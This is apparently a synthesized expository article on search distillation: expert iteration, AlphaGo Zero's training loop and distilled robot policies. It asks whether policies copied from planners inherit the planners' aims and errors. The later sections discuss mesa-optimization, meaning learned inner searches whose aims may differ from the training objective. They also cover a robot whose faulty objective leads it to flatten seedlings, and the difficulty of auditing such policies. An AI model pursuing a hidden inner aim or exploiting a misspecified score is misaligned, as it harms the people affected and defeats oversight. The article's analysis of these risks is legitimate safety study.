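# Policies distilled from search: do they inherit the risks of the planners they imitate?

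## Planners, policies and the question of inherited risk

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that chooses an action by simulating possible futures and comparing their outcomes. Chess and Go engines work this way, as do many programs that steer robots. Planning is slow because the program has to repeat this before every move. Engineers therefore often use search distillation, which trains a neural network to reproduce the planner's choices so that it can act without searching. One form of search distillation, expert iteration, runs in a loop. A search guided by the network produces better choices than the network would make alone, the network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned this way.

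Writers on AI safety have tended to treat programs that plan and networks that react as different kinds of danger. A network distilled from a planner fits neither category well, because it runs no visible search but learned from moves that a search chose. Whether it inherits the planner's risks along with the planner's skill depends on what distillation transfers.

### Policies, values and search

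A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, $g$ is the task, and $\pi$ is the policy from which the action is drawn. A policy can be a table with one row per situation, but in modern systems it is usually a neural network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also uses the word for rules that run an explicit search before selecting an action, which makes every planner a policy. A narrower usage is more helpful for comparing the two, with "planner" reserved for systems that search and "policy" for those that select an action in one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output.

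A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the expected sum of future rewards:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ \pi\,\right]$$

The symbol $s$ is the situation, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible chance events and actions by the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so reaching the same reward sooner scores slightly higher.

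Tree search uses such estimates to choose moves. Suppose a program playing a board game can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. A value function rates the resulting positions at +5 and −3 after A, and at +1 and +2 after B. A competent opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth −3 and B is worth +1. The program therefore plays B, even though the highest-rated position follows A.

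Real games have far too many possible futures to examine them all. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation, visiting promising actions more often. After 800 simulations, it might have tried B 700 times and A only 100, so it would play B. The program then discards most of this work and searches again once the opponent has moved. While the tree is still in memory, a person can inspect it to find the predicted line of play and the reply that ruled out A.

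### Solving afresh and remembering solutions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, distinguishes between model-based and model-free agents. Model-based agents use an explicit model of the world to predict the results of their actions, while model-free agents learn a policy or a value function directly from experience. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that, when choosing an action, a model-free agent looks up values it stored earlier, whereas a model-based agent simulates consequences, which takes more computation.

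*A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) distinguishes planning at the moment of choice from background planning, which runs beforehand and improves the stored estimates for many situations at once. A distilled policy is close to background planning, since the planning happened during training and only its results remain when the network acts.

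The AI researcher Beren Millidge drew a related line in 2022. Direct optimization works out the best answer afresh for each new situation, as a search does. Amortized optimization learns a function from past solutions, and that function returns an answer to a new situation without solving it. The word "amortized" refers to a large cost at the start that many cheap uses later repay. Millidge wrote both down for a problem in statistics, where one wants to infer a hidden quantity $\theta$ from a piece of data $x$. The direct version is

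$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(\theta; x)\,\|\,p(x, \theta)\,\right]$$

In this formula, $q(\theta; x)$ is a candidate description of what can be inferred about $\theta$ from $x$, and $p(x, \theta)$ is a probability model of how $x$ and $\theta$ occur together. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. The $\arg\min_\theta$ is the value of $\theta$ that minimizes this divergence, and the star denotes that value. The minimization has to be repeated for every new $x$.

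The amortized version starts from a dataset $D$ of problems and their solutions, $(x_1, \theta^*_1), (x_2, \theta^*_2)$ and so on:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\left[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta^*, f_\phi(x))\,\right]$$

Here $f_\phi$ is a function, in practice a neural network with adjustable weights $\phi$, that takes $x$ and returns a guess at the solution. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes guesses that differ from the stored solution $\theta^*$, and $\mathbb{E}_{p(D)}$ averages the penalty over the dataset. Millidge labels the left side $\theta^*_{\text{amortized}}$, but the minimization returns the weights $\phi$. The answer to a new problem is then $f_\phi(x)$. Amos (2022) reports in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that such methods solve some problems many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary optimization.

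In search distillation, $x$ is the situation, $\theta^*$ is the action the search chose and $\phi$ is the policy's weights. Zhu describes essentially the same method for learning from any demonstrator, called behaviour cloning, which adjusts the weights until the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. The formula has no reward term, and a network that matches every recorded choice scores perfectly, whatever computation it uses.

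### The usual safety comparison

A planner can find a harmful strategy that nobody foresaw, because it evaluates futures that no person has looked at, and more computing power lets it evaluate more of them. But its plan is a list of predicted steps that somebody can check before the planner acts. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites several safety proposals that depend on an accurate predictive model for this kind of checking.

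A policy has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It repeats what worked in training, so it is less likely to surprise anyone, but the reasons for its actions are spread across millions of weights. Richens and colleagues observe that such black-box agents are hard to audit and correct, especially where the agent knows its environment better than its supervisor does. Millidge based a safety argument on a similar contrast, and the argument immediately drew objections.

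Search distillation complicates the comparison between planners and policies because a distilled policy could combine the worse feature of each, using strategies found by search but storing them in a form that nobody can read. Whether it does so depends on what "inherit" means, and the question can be read in at least four ways.

1. Does the policy choose the actions that the planner would have chosen?
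2. Does it reach them in the planner's way, by predicting and comparing futures?
3. Does it pursue the planner's aim?
4. Does it make the planner's errors?

Training rewards copying the planner's actions, so this is the easiest to confirm, at least in familiar situations. But a policy trains on situations produced by the planner's actions and then acts in situations produced by its own, so Zhu warns that small mistakes can compound. If a policy has a 1 percent chance of departing from the planner at each step, it has only a 37 percent chance of matching the planner for a hundred steps, and after the first departure it may be in a situation the training data never covered. Plain imitation also has no mechanism for improving on the demonstrator, so in expert iteration the improvement has to come from the search.

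The planner's way of computing is much harder to establish from outside. Two networks can agree on every training example while one holds a huge collection of habits and the other has learned look-ahead, a representation of future actions or states, formed inside the network, that affects its present choice. There is some theory on what a capable policy must contain. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a predictive model of its environment encoded in its policy, whether or not its designers built one in. Their method offers the agent either-or goals and infers from its choices which outcome is more likely. The error in any recovered probability $P$ is at most

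$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and $\delta$ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an agent with $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a fifty-fifty event comes out correct to within about 0.11. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and to less general ones.

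This is much weaker than showing that planning is inherited. The theorem shows that the agent has the information, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show the agent using it to plan. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. The proof also doesn't cover networks with a single fixed goal, which include most game-playing policies.

An engineer can point to a planner's aim in the line of code that scores outcomes, but a network trained on the planner's choices has no such line. The network might have no aim in any useful sense, or it might aim for something close to the planner's score, or for some other quantity that correlated with the score during training. If the network runs its own optimization process, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its aim may differ from the one it was trained on.

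A planner can make errors because its score leaves something out, its model of the world is wrong, or its search stops too early. These errors shape the recorded choices, so a policy that copies them faithfully inherits the errors and adds its own. The policy also loses the planner's ability to search longer, which can sometimes reveal that the first choice was bad.

### The delivery robot

A robot might carry parcels from a garden gate to the door of a house, using a planner that scores routes only on time. The path takes 14 seconds and the straight line across a flower bed takes 10, so the robot crosses the bed. The planner calculates correctly, but its score has no term for flowers. An engineer who reads the plan will see that the route crosses the flower bed and can forbid that route.

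Now a network learns to copy the planner over thousands of deliveries, with the layout of the garden as part of its input. It also crosses the bed, so it has inherited the planner's action and the effect of the faulty score. We can't tell from these deliveries whether the network internally compares 10 with 14.

Suppose the owner fences off the flower bed, and somebody leaves open a gap into a plot of seedlings, through which the robot could reach the door in 11 seconds. The network receives the new layout but no further training. If it learned only a habit, it will drive up to the fence and stop, or keep pushing at it. If some training deliveries included a blocked bed, it may take the path instead, which is slower and harmless. A network that inherited the planning is more capable but also more dangerous, because it will find the gap and flatten the seedlings, a harm that no demonstration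 contained.

One result like this would not be conclusive, because a robot following a crude rule such as "head for the door over whatever ground is open" might also cross the seedlings without predicting anything. A stricter test puts the gap behind the robot, so that the fast route starts by leading away from the door, and adds a decoy gap that leads nowhere.

The test applies a general idea of consequentialist behaviour, which is choosing actions for their predicted results, so that the actions change when the results would change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent formally as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat alone does not meet this definition, because it would keep turning the heater on even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat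 together with the process that created it does, because its designers would have built it differently had they known. The paper applies the same reasoning to trained policies. Once its weights are fixed, a policy will in general not adapt, so the agent is the whole training process. There can be exceptions, and a distilled policy that found the gap to the seedlings would be a candidate.

### The same test on rats, mice and people

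Psychologists have run experiments of this sort for decades. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the classic version. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then pairs the pellets with a drug that causes sickness, until the rat rejects them. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever but provides no pellets, so that the rat cannot learn anything new from pressing. A rat whose pressing is goal-directed presses less, while one that presses out of habit continues, even though it would refuse a pellet if it got one.

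Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found both patterns in 27 mice that worked for a flavoured drink. Mice with two days of training on the final reward schedule pressed less after they had drunk their fill of that flavour, while mice with seven days made no distinction. In a further test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait. The mice with more training pressed more and so got less to drink.

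Making the food unpleasant changes the value of an outcome, while adding a fence changes where the robot's actions lead. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated an agent that stores, for each place, how often it can expect to visit every other place later. When a reward appeared somewhere new, the agent combined it with the stored predictions and immediately took the shortest route. When a barrier blocked its usual route, it walked up to the barrier, because the stored predictions still ran through it. A fully model-based agent handled both changes. An agent can therefore look like a planner in a devaluation test without planning at the moment of choice, so the altered garden is the more demanding test. It is also the more practical test for a distilled network. Engineers who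 add a penalty for flowers to the planner's score change the planner immediately, but the copy does not change until they retrain it.

Such tests can also mislead. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested 107 students after one or three days of training and found that the extra training made no difference to habits. The students who appeared habitual were mostly those for whom the devaluation had not worked properly, for instance because they had misunderstood the instructions. It would be a similar mistake to call the robot's network habitual if its input never showed the fence.

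A habit can also hide an ability that the animal still has. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the heavily trained mice became sensitive to the value of the drink again. Bouton reports that a change of surroundings can also restore this sensitivity in rats. A network that fails one behavioural test may likewise contain planning that the test did not reveal.

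### Measuring play and looking inside

The usual measure of strength for game-playing programs is the Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 76 percent against the weaker player, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent. Comparing a policy's rating with and without search shows how much of the playing strength comes from the network alone.

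Researchers cannot learn from ratings how the network chooses, so they examine its activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass. Many of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as words or the squares of a chessboard, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which refines the description of every piece. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information from one piece to another.

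A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some feature from a network's activations. For the robot's network, a probe might use the activations when the robot is at the gate to predict whether its route will later cross the seedlings. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

The remaining tools intervene on the network's internal activity. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, activations from a garden with the gap open can be copied into a run with the gap closed, to see whether the network then chooses the open-gap route. Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average, and measures what the network can no longer do. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations to change behaviour in a particular way. If adding the pattern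 for "gap open" sends the robot towards a closed gap, that is fairly good evidence that the network's choice of route depends on the pattern.

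## AlphaGo Zero: how a network learns to reproduce a search

*Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search Planning* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) applied search distillation in its simplest form to seven Atari games. For most of the games, the tree search simulated 10,000 possible continuations of up to 300 steps before each action. The search took seconds per action, while the network trained to imitate it took about a ten-thousandth of a second.

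The search played each game 800 times to produce the training data. One network learned to predict the value that the search gave to every action, and another learned only which action the search chose. The network trained on choices usually scored higher, and more than doubled the other network's score in two games. Guo and colleagues also let a partly trained network play, and used the search to label each situation it reached with the action the search would have taken. This addresses the problem of compounding mistakes, because the training data then includes situations that the network's own mistakes lead to. This method raised the score in four of the seven games.

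Even so, the network trained in this way scored lower than the search in every game: 2,701 against 3,257 in Seaquest, 215 against 406 in Breakout and 670 against 2,354 in Space Invaders. Part of the gap arose because the search could read and copy the game's internal state, whereas the network received only the last four frames on the screen.

In Seaquest, the network also inherited an error from the search. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and can rescue divers, but the game awards points for divers only after the submarine has brought six of them to the surface. That takes longer than the search could look ahead, so its moves were not aimed at collecting divers, and neither were the network's. Guo and colleagues traced the fault directly to the training data. The divers were visible on the network's screen, but copying the search more accurately would not have corrected the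 error.

### Expert iteration in Hex

The search in the Atari experiment never improved because it did not use the trained network. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) made the network part of the search and called the method expert iteration. The search is the expert and the network is the apprentice. Each round has four steps.

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supply a set of positions.
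2. The expert searches from each position, and the program records the result as a training target.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict these targets.
4. The new apprentice guides the search, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

They tested the method on Hex, a board game in which one player tries to connect the north and south edges with a chain of stones and the other tries to connect east and west. Their first experiments covered only the imitation step and examined what the apprentice should copy. The expert was an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move.

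One option is the chosen move $a^*$, which gives the loss $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$. The other is the share of visits that each move received:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that tried move $a$ from position $s$, and $n(s)$ is the total. If a search splits its visits 5,200 to 4,800 between two moves, the chosen-move target treats the second move as wrong, while the visit shares show that the choice was close.

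After training on 100,000 positions, the two kinds of network were about equally good at predicting the search's top move, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 percent. But the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57 percent of games between them. Its mistakes were more often in decisions that mattered little.

Anthony and colleagues then added three more batches of 100,000 positions from the apprentice's own play, which brought another 120 points. The final apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. An equally strong player would win at least that many about one time in five, so the result is good evidence that the apprentice matched the search in strength, but not that it surpassed it. Nor does the result show that the two chose the same moves, since the earlier visit-share network played well even though its first choice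 differed from the search's almost half the time.

They then used the apprentice to guide the search, and the guided search won 97 percent of games against the same search without it. With twice as many simulations, the plain search would have won 56 percent. As training continued, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts.

### How AlphaGo Zero searches and learns

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for Go, with roughly 100,000 times as much computation by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with two outputs:

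$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The input $s$ is the board position with its recent history, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The network outputs a policy $p$, which gives a probability for each move, and a value function $v$, which estimates who will win as a number between −1 and 1. The two outputs share most of the network's layers.

The search keeps three numbers for each move $a$ from each position $s$ in its tree. $N(s,a)$ counts visits, $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gave the move at the outset. Every simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest $Q + U$, where

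$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The bonus $U$ is large for moves that the network favours and shrinks as the search visits them. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the value. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes the result in the averages along the path. Unlike earlier Go programs, AlphaGo Zero does not play the simulated game out to the end.

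After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply these probabilities favour the most-visited move. At $\tau = 1$ they equal each move's share of the visits, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. In training games, the program samples its first 30 moves from $\pi$ with $\tau = 1$, then uses a temperature close to zero.

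When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, which the program records as $z = +1$ or $-1$ from the viewpoint of the player to move. It stores one example $(s, \pi, z)$ for every position in the game and adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The term $-\pi \cdot \log p$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the network's probabilities predict those of the search. It has the same form as Anthony and colleagues' visit-share loss. The term $c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorize its examples. The game's result enters the loss only through $(z-v)^2$, so the policy output is trained to imitate the search as a demonstrator.

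### One update, worked through

Suppose a position offers three moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let $c_{\text{puct}}$ be 1. After 100 simulations, the moves have 60, 30 and 10 visits, and all three look about equally good. Their bonuses are then 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09, so the next visits depend almost entirely on the moves' estimated values.

Now a simulation finds a strong reply to A. A's average value falls, and most of the remaining simulations go to B. After 1,600 simulations, A has 200 visits, B has 1,300 and C has 100. Average values of 0.19, 0.30 and 0.27 would fit these counts, since adding the current bonuses of 0.12, 0.01 and 0.04 gives each move a total of about 0.31.

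At $\tau = 1$, the training targets are the visit shares.

| Move | Network before the search | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 200 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,300 | 0.8125 |
| C | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0625 |

Using natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is

$$-(0.125 \ln 0.6 + 0.8125 \ln 0.3 + 0.0625 \ln 0.1) \approx 1.19$$

Its lowest possible value is about 0.60, which occurs when the network's probabilities match the target probabilities exactly. The minimum is above zero because the target spreads probability over three moves.

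The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each score is the network's probability minus the target. For A, B and C the slopes are 0.475, −0.5125 and 0.0375, so training lowers A's score, raises B's by a similar amount and barely changes C's. Subtracting these slopes from the scores once would change the probabilities to about 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10 and reduce the cross-entropy to 0.80. In practice, training adjusts weights that all positions share, using 2,048 positions at a time, and each adjustment is much smaller.

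If the search had instead made 960, 480 and 160 visits, the targets would have matched the network's original probabilities. The slopes would all have been zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the 1,600 simulations. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns people with little computing power that when low-compute searches mostly repeat the network's preferences, they can produce a great many positions with very little new information.

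### What the training example leaves out

The stored training example leaves out the reply that refuted move A, which appears only in the search tree. The example consists of the board, the winner and 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The network learns to give A a low probability in positions like this one. It might learn to recognize the reply that makes A bad, or it might use some other feature of the board that predicts the low probability equally well. The target would be the same whether A lost a group of stones in two moves or was merely slow.

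The network can still learn the reply in another way. In the first 30 moves, the program draws its move from $\pi$, so it will play A about one time in eight. The next search then starts from the position after A, and the opponent's strong reply becomes a training target. Later in the game, the program always plays the most-visited move, so this reply would appear in the search tree but not in the training data. By the paper's definitions, the target $\pi$ for those later positions also puts all its weight on a single move.

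The targets also omit the values of the moves, and they do not reliably rank the moves by value. In the worked example, the search rated C at 0.27 and A at 0.19, yet A's target is twice as large as C's. A received many of its visits because the network favoured it before the search. The value output does not supply the missing values, because it learns to predict the winner of the game rather than the averages in the tree.

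After each move, the program keeps the branch below the chosen move as a start for the next search and discards the rest of the tree. Up to 1,600 newly evaluated positions have then contributed to a single training example. This is useful for engineering because, as Anthony and colleagues point out, a summary of each plan takes up well under a kilobyte, so many machines can search in parallel and exchange results over a slow connection. But unless the engineers save the trees, the evidence needed to check the plans is gone before the network has learned from the search.

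### The network without its search

Silver and colleagues tested the trained network without search, having it always play its most probable move. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, at five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185.

Search distillation transferred a great deal of skill to the network but did not make the search redundant. AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144 with a search running on 176 graphics processors. By the Elo formula, the newer network would score about 37 percent against it using a single forward pass per move. But the network alone is rated 2,130 points below the network with search, and by the same formula it would win about one game in 200,000 against that stronger version.

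This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the network failed to learn. The searches that supplied its targets took 0.4 seconds each, while the player rated 5,185 had about twelve times as long. The training positions also came from games in which the search chose the moves, so the network's mistakes can compound when it plays without search. Anthony and colleagues took their positions from games played by the network itself, which should reduce this problem.

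The Hex result and the Go ratings are therefore compatible. In Hex, the network matched a fixed and fairly weak search on a small board. In Go, every improvement in the network also improved the search, so the network was always imitating a search stronger than itself.

### Search as a compromise with the network

Visit counts can look like an arbitrary by-product of the search. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill and colleagues (2020) show that they come close to solving a well-defined problem:

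$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{y}\left[\,\sum_a Q(s,a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\,p\,\|\,y\,\right]\right], \qquad \lambda_N = c_{\text{puct}}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

Here $y$ is any way of dividing probability among the moves, $N$ is the total number of simulations and $|A|$ is the number of available moves. The sum is the average value of moves chosen according to $y$. The KL divergence penalizes departures from the network's original probabilities $p$, with weight $\lambda_N$. Adding such a penalty to an objective is called regularization.

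The exact solution is

$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, p(a)}{\alpha - Q(s,a)}$$

with the constant $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Putting in the numbers from the worked example gives 0.126 for A, 0.811 for B and 0.064 for C, almost exactly the visit shares. Grill and colleagues prove that each new visit goes to the move that would most improve the objective. If the best solution stays fixed during the search, the visit shares (counting one extra visit per move) differ from it by at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, which is about 0.001 for three moves and 1,600 simulations.

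The penalty weakens as the search runs longer. With 16 simulations and the same values, $\lambda_N$ is 0.21 instead of 0.025, and the solution gives A a probability of 0.48 and B 0.41. A network trained on such a short search would still give the highest probability to A, the move with the lowest value. This also explains more precisely why a network learns so little from short searches.

So the policy imitates a compromise between each move's estimated chance of winning and the probability the previous network gave that move, rather than a planner that simply picks the move with the best chance of winning. Some of what appears to come from the planner therefore comes from an earlier version of the policy.

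The result also makes the distinction between model-based and model-free agents less sharp. Regularized policy optimization is a standard way to train model-free agents. It improves the policy in small steps, usually with values estimated from experience. AlphaGo Zero can be described the same way, except that its values come from a tree search. The same program can therefore be viewed as a planner that looks ahead or as a policy that changes gradually.

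Grill and colleagues expected visit counts to be poor targets when searches are short. A newly discovered good move may need many more visits before it shows up in the counts, five visits allow only coarse proportions, and the search gathers no new evidence about moves it never tries. They tested this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that searches in a model it has learned. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, they replaced the visit counts with the exact solution $\bar{\pi}$ for searching, acting and learning.

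With five simulations per move, the new version did much better, mostly because of the improved training target. From about 24 simulations, the two versions performed similarly, and at 50 the change of target alone made no noticeable difference. Leaving the values out of the record therefore weakens play mainly when the search is short. The exact solution would be little more useful to an inspector, though, because it also gives only one probability per move and no replies.

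### How each network steers the next search

The network guides the search through $P$, which affects which positions are explored, and $v$, which affects how good they appear. The search results then determine how the next network changes. Grill and colleagues criticize this mutual dependence because changing the rule for choosing moves inside the tree also changes what the network learns.

This loop can keep missing a good move. Suppose the worked example had a fourth move, D, with a prior probability of 0.001. An untried move starts with a value of zero, and after 1,600 simulations the bonus for D has grown only to 0.04, far below the 0.31 that the other moves reach. The search therefore never tries D, even if D would win the game. The training target for D is then zero, so training pushes its probability down further.

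AlphaGo Zero counters this by adding random noise to the probabilities at the current position, mixing 75 percent of the network's probability with 25 percent noise. If D drew a noise value of 0.1, its prior would rise to about 0.026, and the search would try it within the first 200 simulations. If the result were good, the search would visit D more often, which would raise its target. But the noise applies only to the first move of each simulated line, so deeper in the tree the search still depends on the network's probabilities to find the reply that matters.

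AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it to produce training games. The new network, combined with search, played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if the new one won more than 55 percent. AlphaZero, the version that also plays chess and shogi, doesn't use this test. It keeps updating one network and always uses the latest weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

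In both programs, the planner changes along with the network, so aims and errors do not pass only from planner to policy. The rules of the game and the way they determine a winner are fixed, but almost everything else the planner uses to judge moves comes from earlier networks. An error shared by the network and the search can persist as long as it does not lose games in self-play, because there is no outside player to exploit it.

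The same loop can discover strategies that no human demonstrated. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher. It started from random play, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations that nobody had known. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54 percent of professional moves in a test set, compared with 49 percent for the network that had learned from self-play for three days. But the human-trained network had copied a weaker player, and when each network was combined with search, the self-taught one was already winning after its first 24 hours of training.

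### Robots that learn from their own searches

Engineers now also use the loop for physical tasks, although robots choose from a continuous range of movements rather than a short list of legal moves. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to unload boxes from a truck. They used a simpler form of expert iteration without a search tree, in which the program tries several of the policy's proposals in simulation and trains on the best one.

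Their results show how a narrow policy weakens the search that depends on it. The original demonstrator could pick up the boxes in several ways, but ordinary recordings contain only one action for each situation. In one situation with four possible grasps, all ten proposals from a policy trained on such recordings were for the same grasp. A second policy learned from a dataset of the same size that covered fewer situations but recorded ten alternative actions for each, and its ten proposals covered three of the four grasps. Expert iteration made the second policy faster at unloading but hardly changed the first policy's speed, because the first policy's proposals gave the search little to choose between. Collecting the alternative actions took about 30 times as much computation.

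*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a full tree search to teach robots to pack shelves and stack objects. The robots started with recordings of how to pick up and place single objects. A search in a physics simulator then found ways to combine these movements into long plans, and a policy and a value function learned from the resulting trees.

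The policy learns from every physically feasible action in the tree, whether or not it led to success, so it mainly learns what the robot can do. The value function learns which actions tend to lead to a finished task. On unseen shelf-packing problems, the policy's success rate rose from 13.3 to 46.7 percent over successive rounds, and reached 80 percent with the help of the value function. The search also improved, from about 3.4 complete plans per 25 iterations at first to about 20 later.

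Once trained, the robot uses neither the search nor the simulator. It samples several possible placements, scores each with the value function and carries out the highest-scoring one. When clearing a table, it gave high scores to placing cups near the edge of a tray, which leaves room for later plates. In small tests on a real robot, it succeeded in two of three attempts at packing a shelf and one of three at clearing a table. In the simulator, each search tree used 95 megabytes and contained the whole sequence of placements behind a successful plan. The deployed robot produces a score for putting the cup at the edge, but no list of the later steps that make the edge a good place for it.

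## The dispute over what the trained network contains

AlphaGo Zero's network plays Go well even without search. Eric Jang, who has trained neural networks for robots, said in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*) that he had always found it "very mysterious" how a ten-layer network could stand in for such a deep search.

The network might run a small search of its own, or it might recognize good moves without predicting anything. Most arguments over which it does date from 2019 to 2022, when people had little evidence about the internal workings of strong networks and so reasoned from what training rewards.

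### Why training might produce an inner search

The standard case for an inner search comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. A mesa-optimizer has to meet this definition too. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process's objective the base objective.

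Compression is one reason to expect mesa-optimizers. Suppose a maze has 100,000 junctions with two exits each. A list of the correct turns takes about 12 kilobytes, while a program that finds a path through any maze takes less than one. If training favours short descriptions, it could produce the general program even though it used only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues think this kind of compression is useful in chess and Go, because the number of positions is enormous but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well in all of them.

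They also offer a toy model. An environment has $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Building a network that performs $x$ bits of optimization for itself in each situation uses up $f(x)$ of these bits, and training divides the rest among the $N$ situations. The best choice is

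$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

For instance, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $10x^2$. With 20 kinds of situation, the best network gets 49.5 bits per situation from training and 1 from its own search. With 100 kinds, it gets 7.5 from training and 5 from search. With 200 or more kinds, all of the training goes into building the search. Almost every position in the middle of a Go game is new, so by this reasoning Go should strongly favour an inner search.

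The model assumes that a search takes the same effort to build however varied the environment is. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the online version of this part of the argument, objected that a useful search depends on knowledge of its domain, and that some problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure. One author agreed that the effort would vary, but expected it to vary less than the amount of optimization that different environments require.

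Hubinger and colleagues also list conditions that work against inner search. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may never assemble a search that helps only once most of its parts are in place. A limit on running time should also favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance. Search distillation imposes such a limit, since engineers use it to get a policy that acts quickly. Their theory therefore gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that a distilled policy searches internally.

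### What an inner search would aim for

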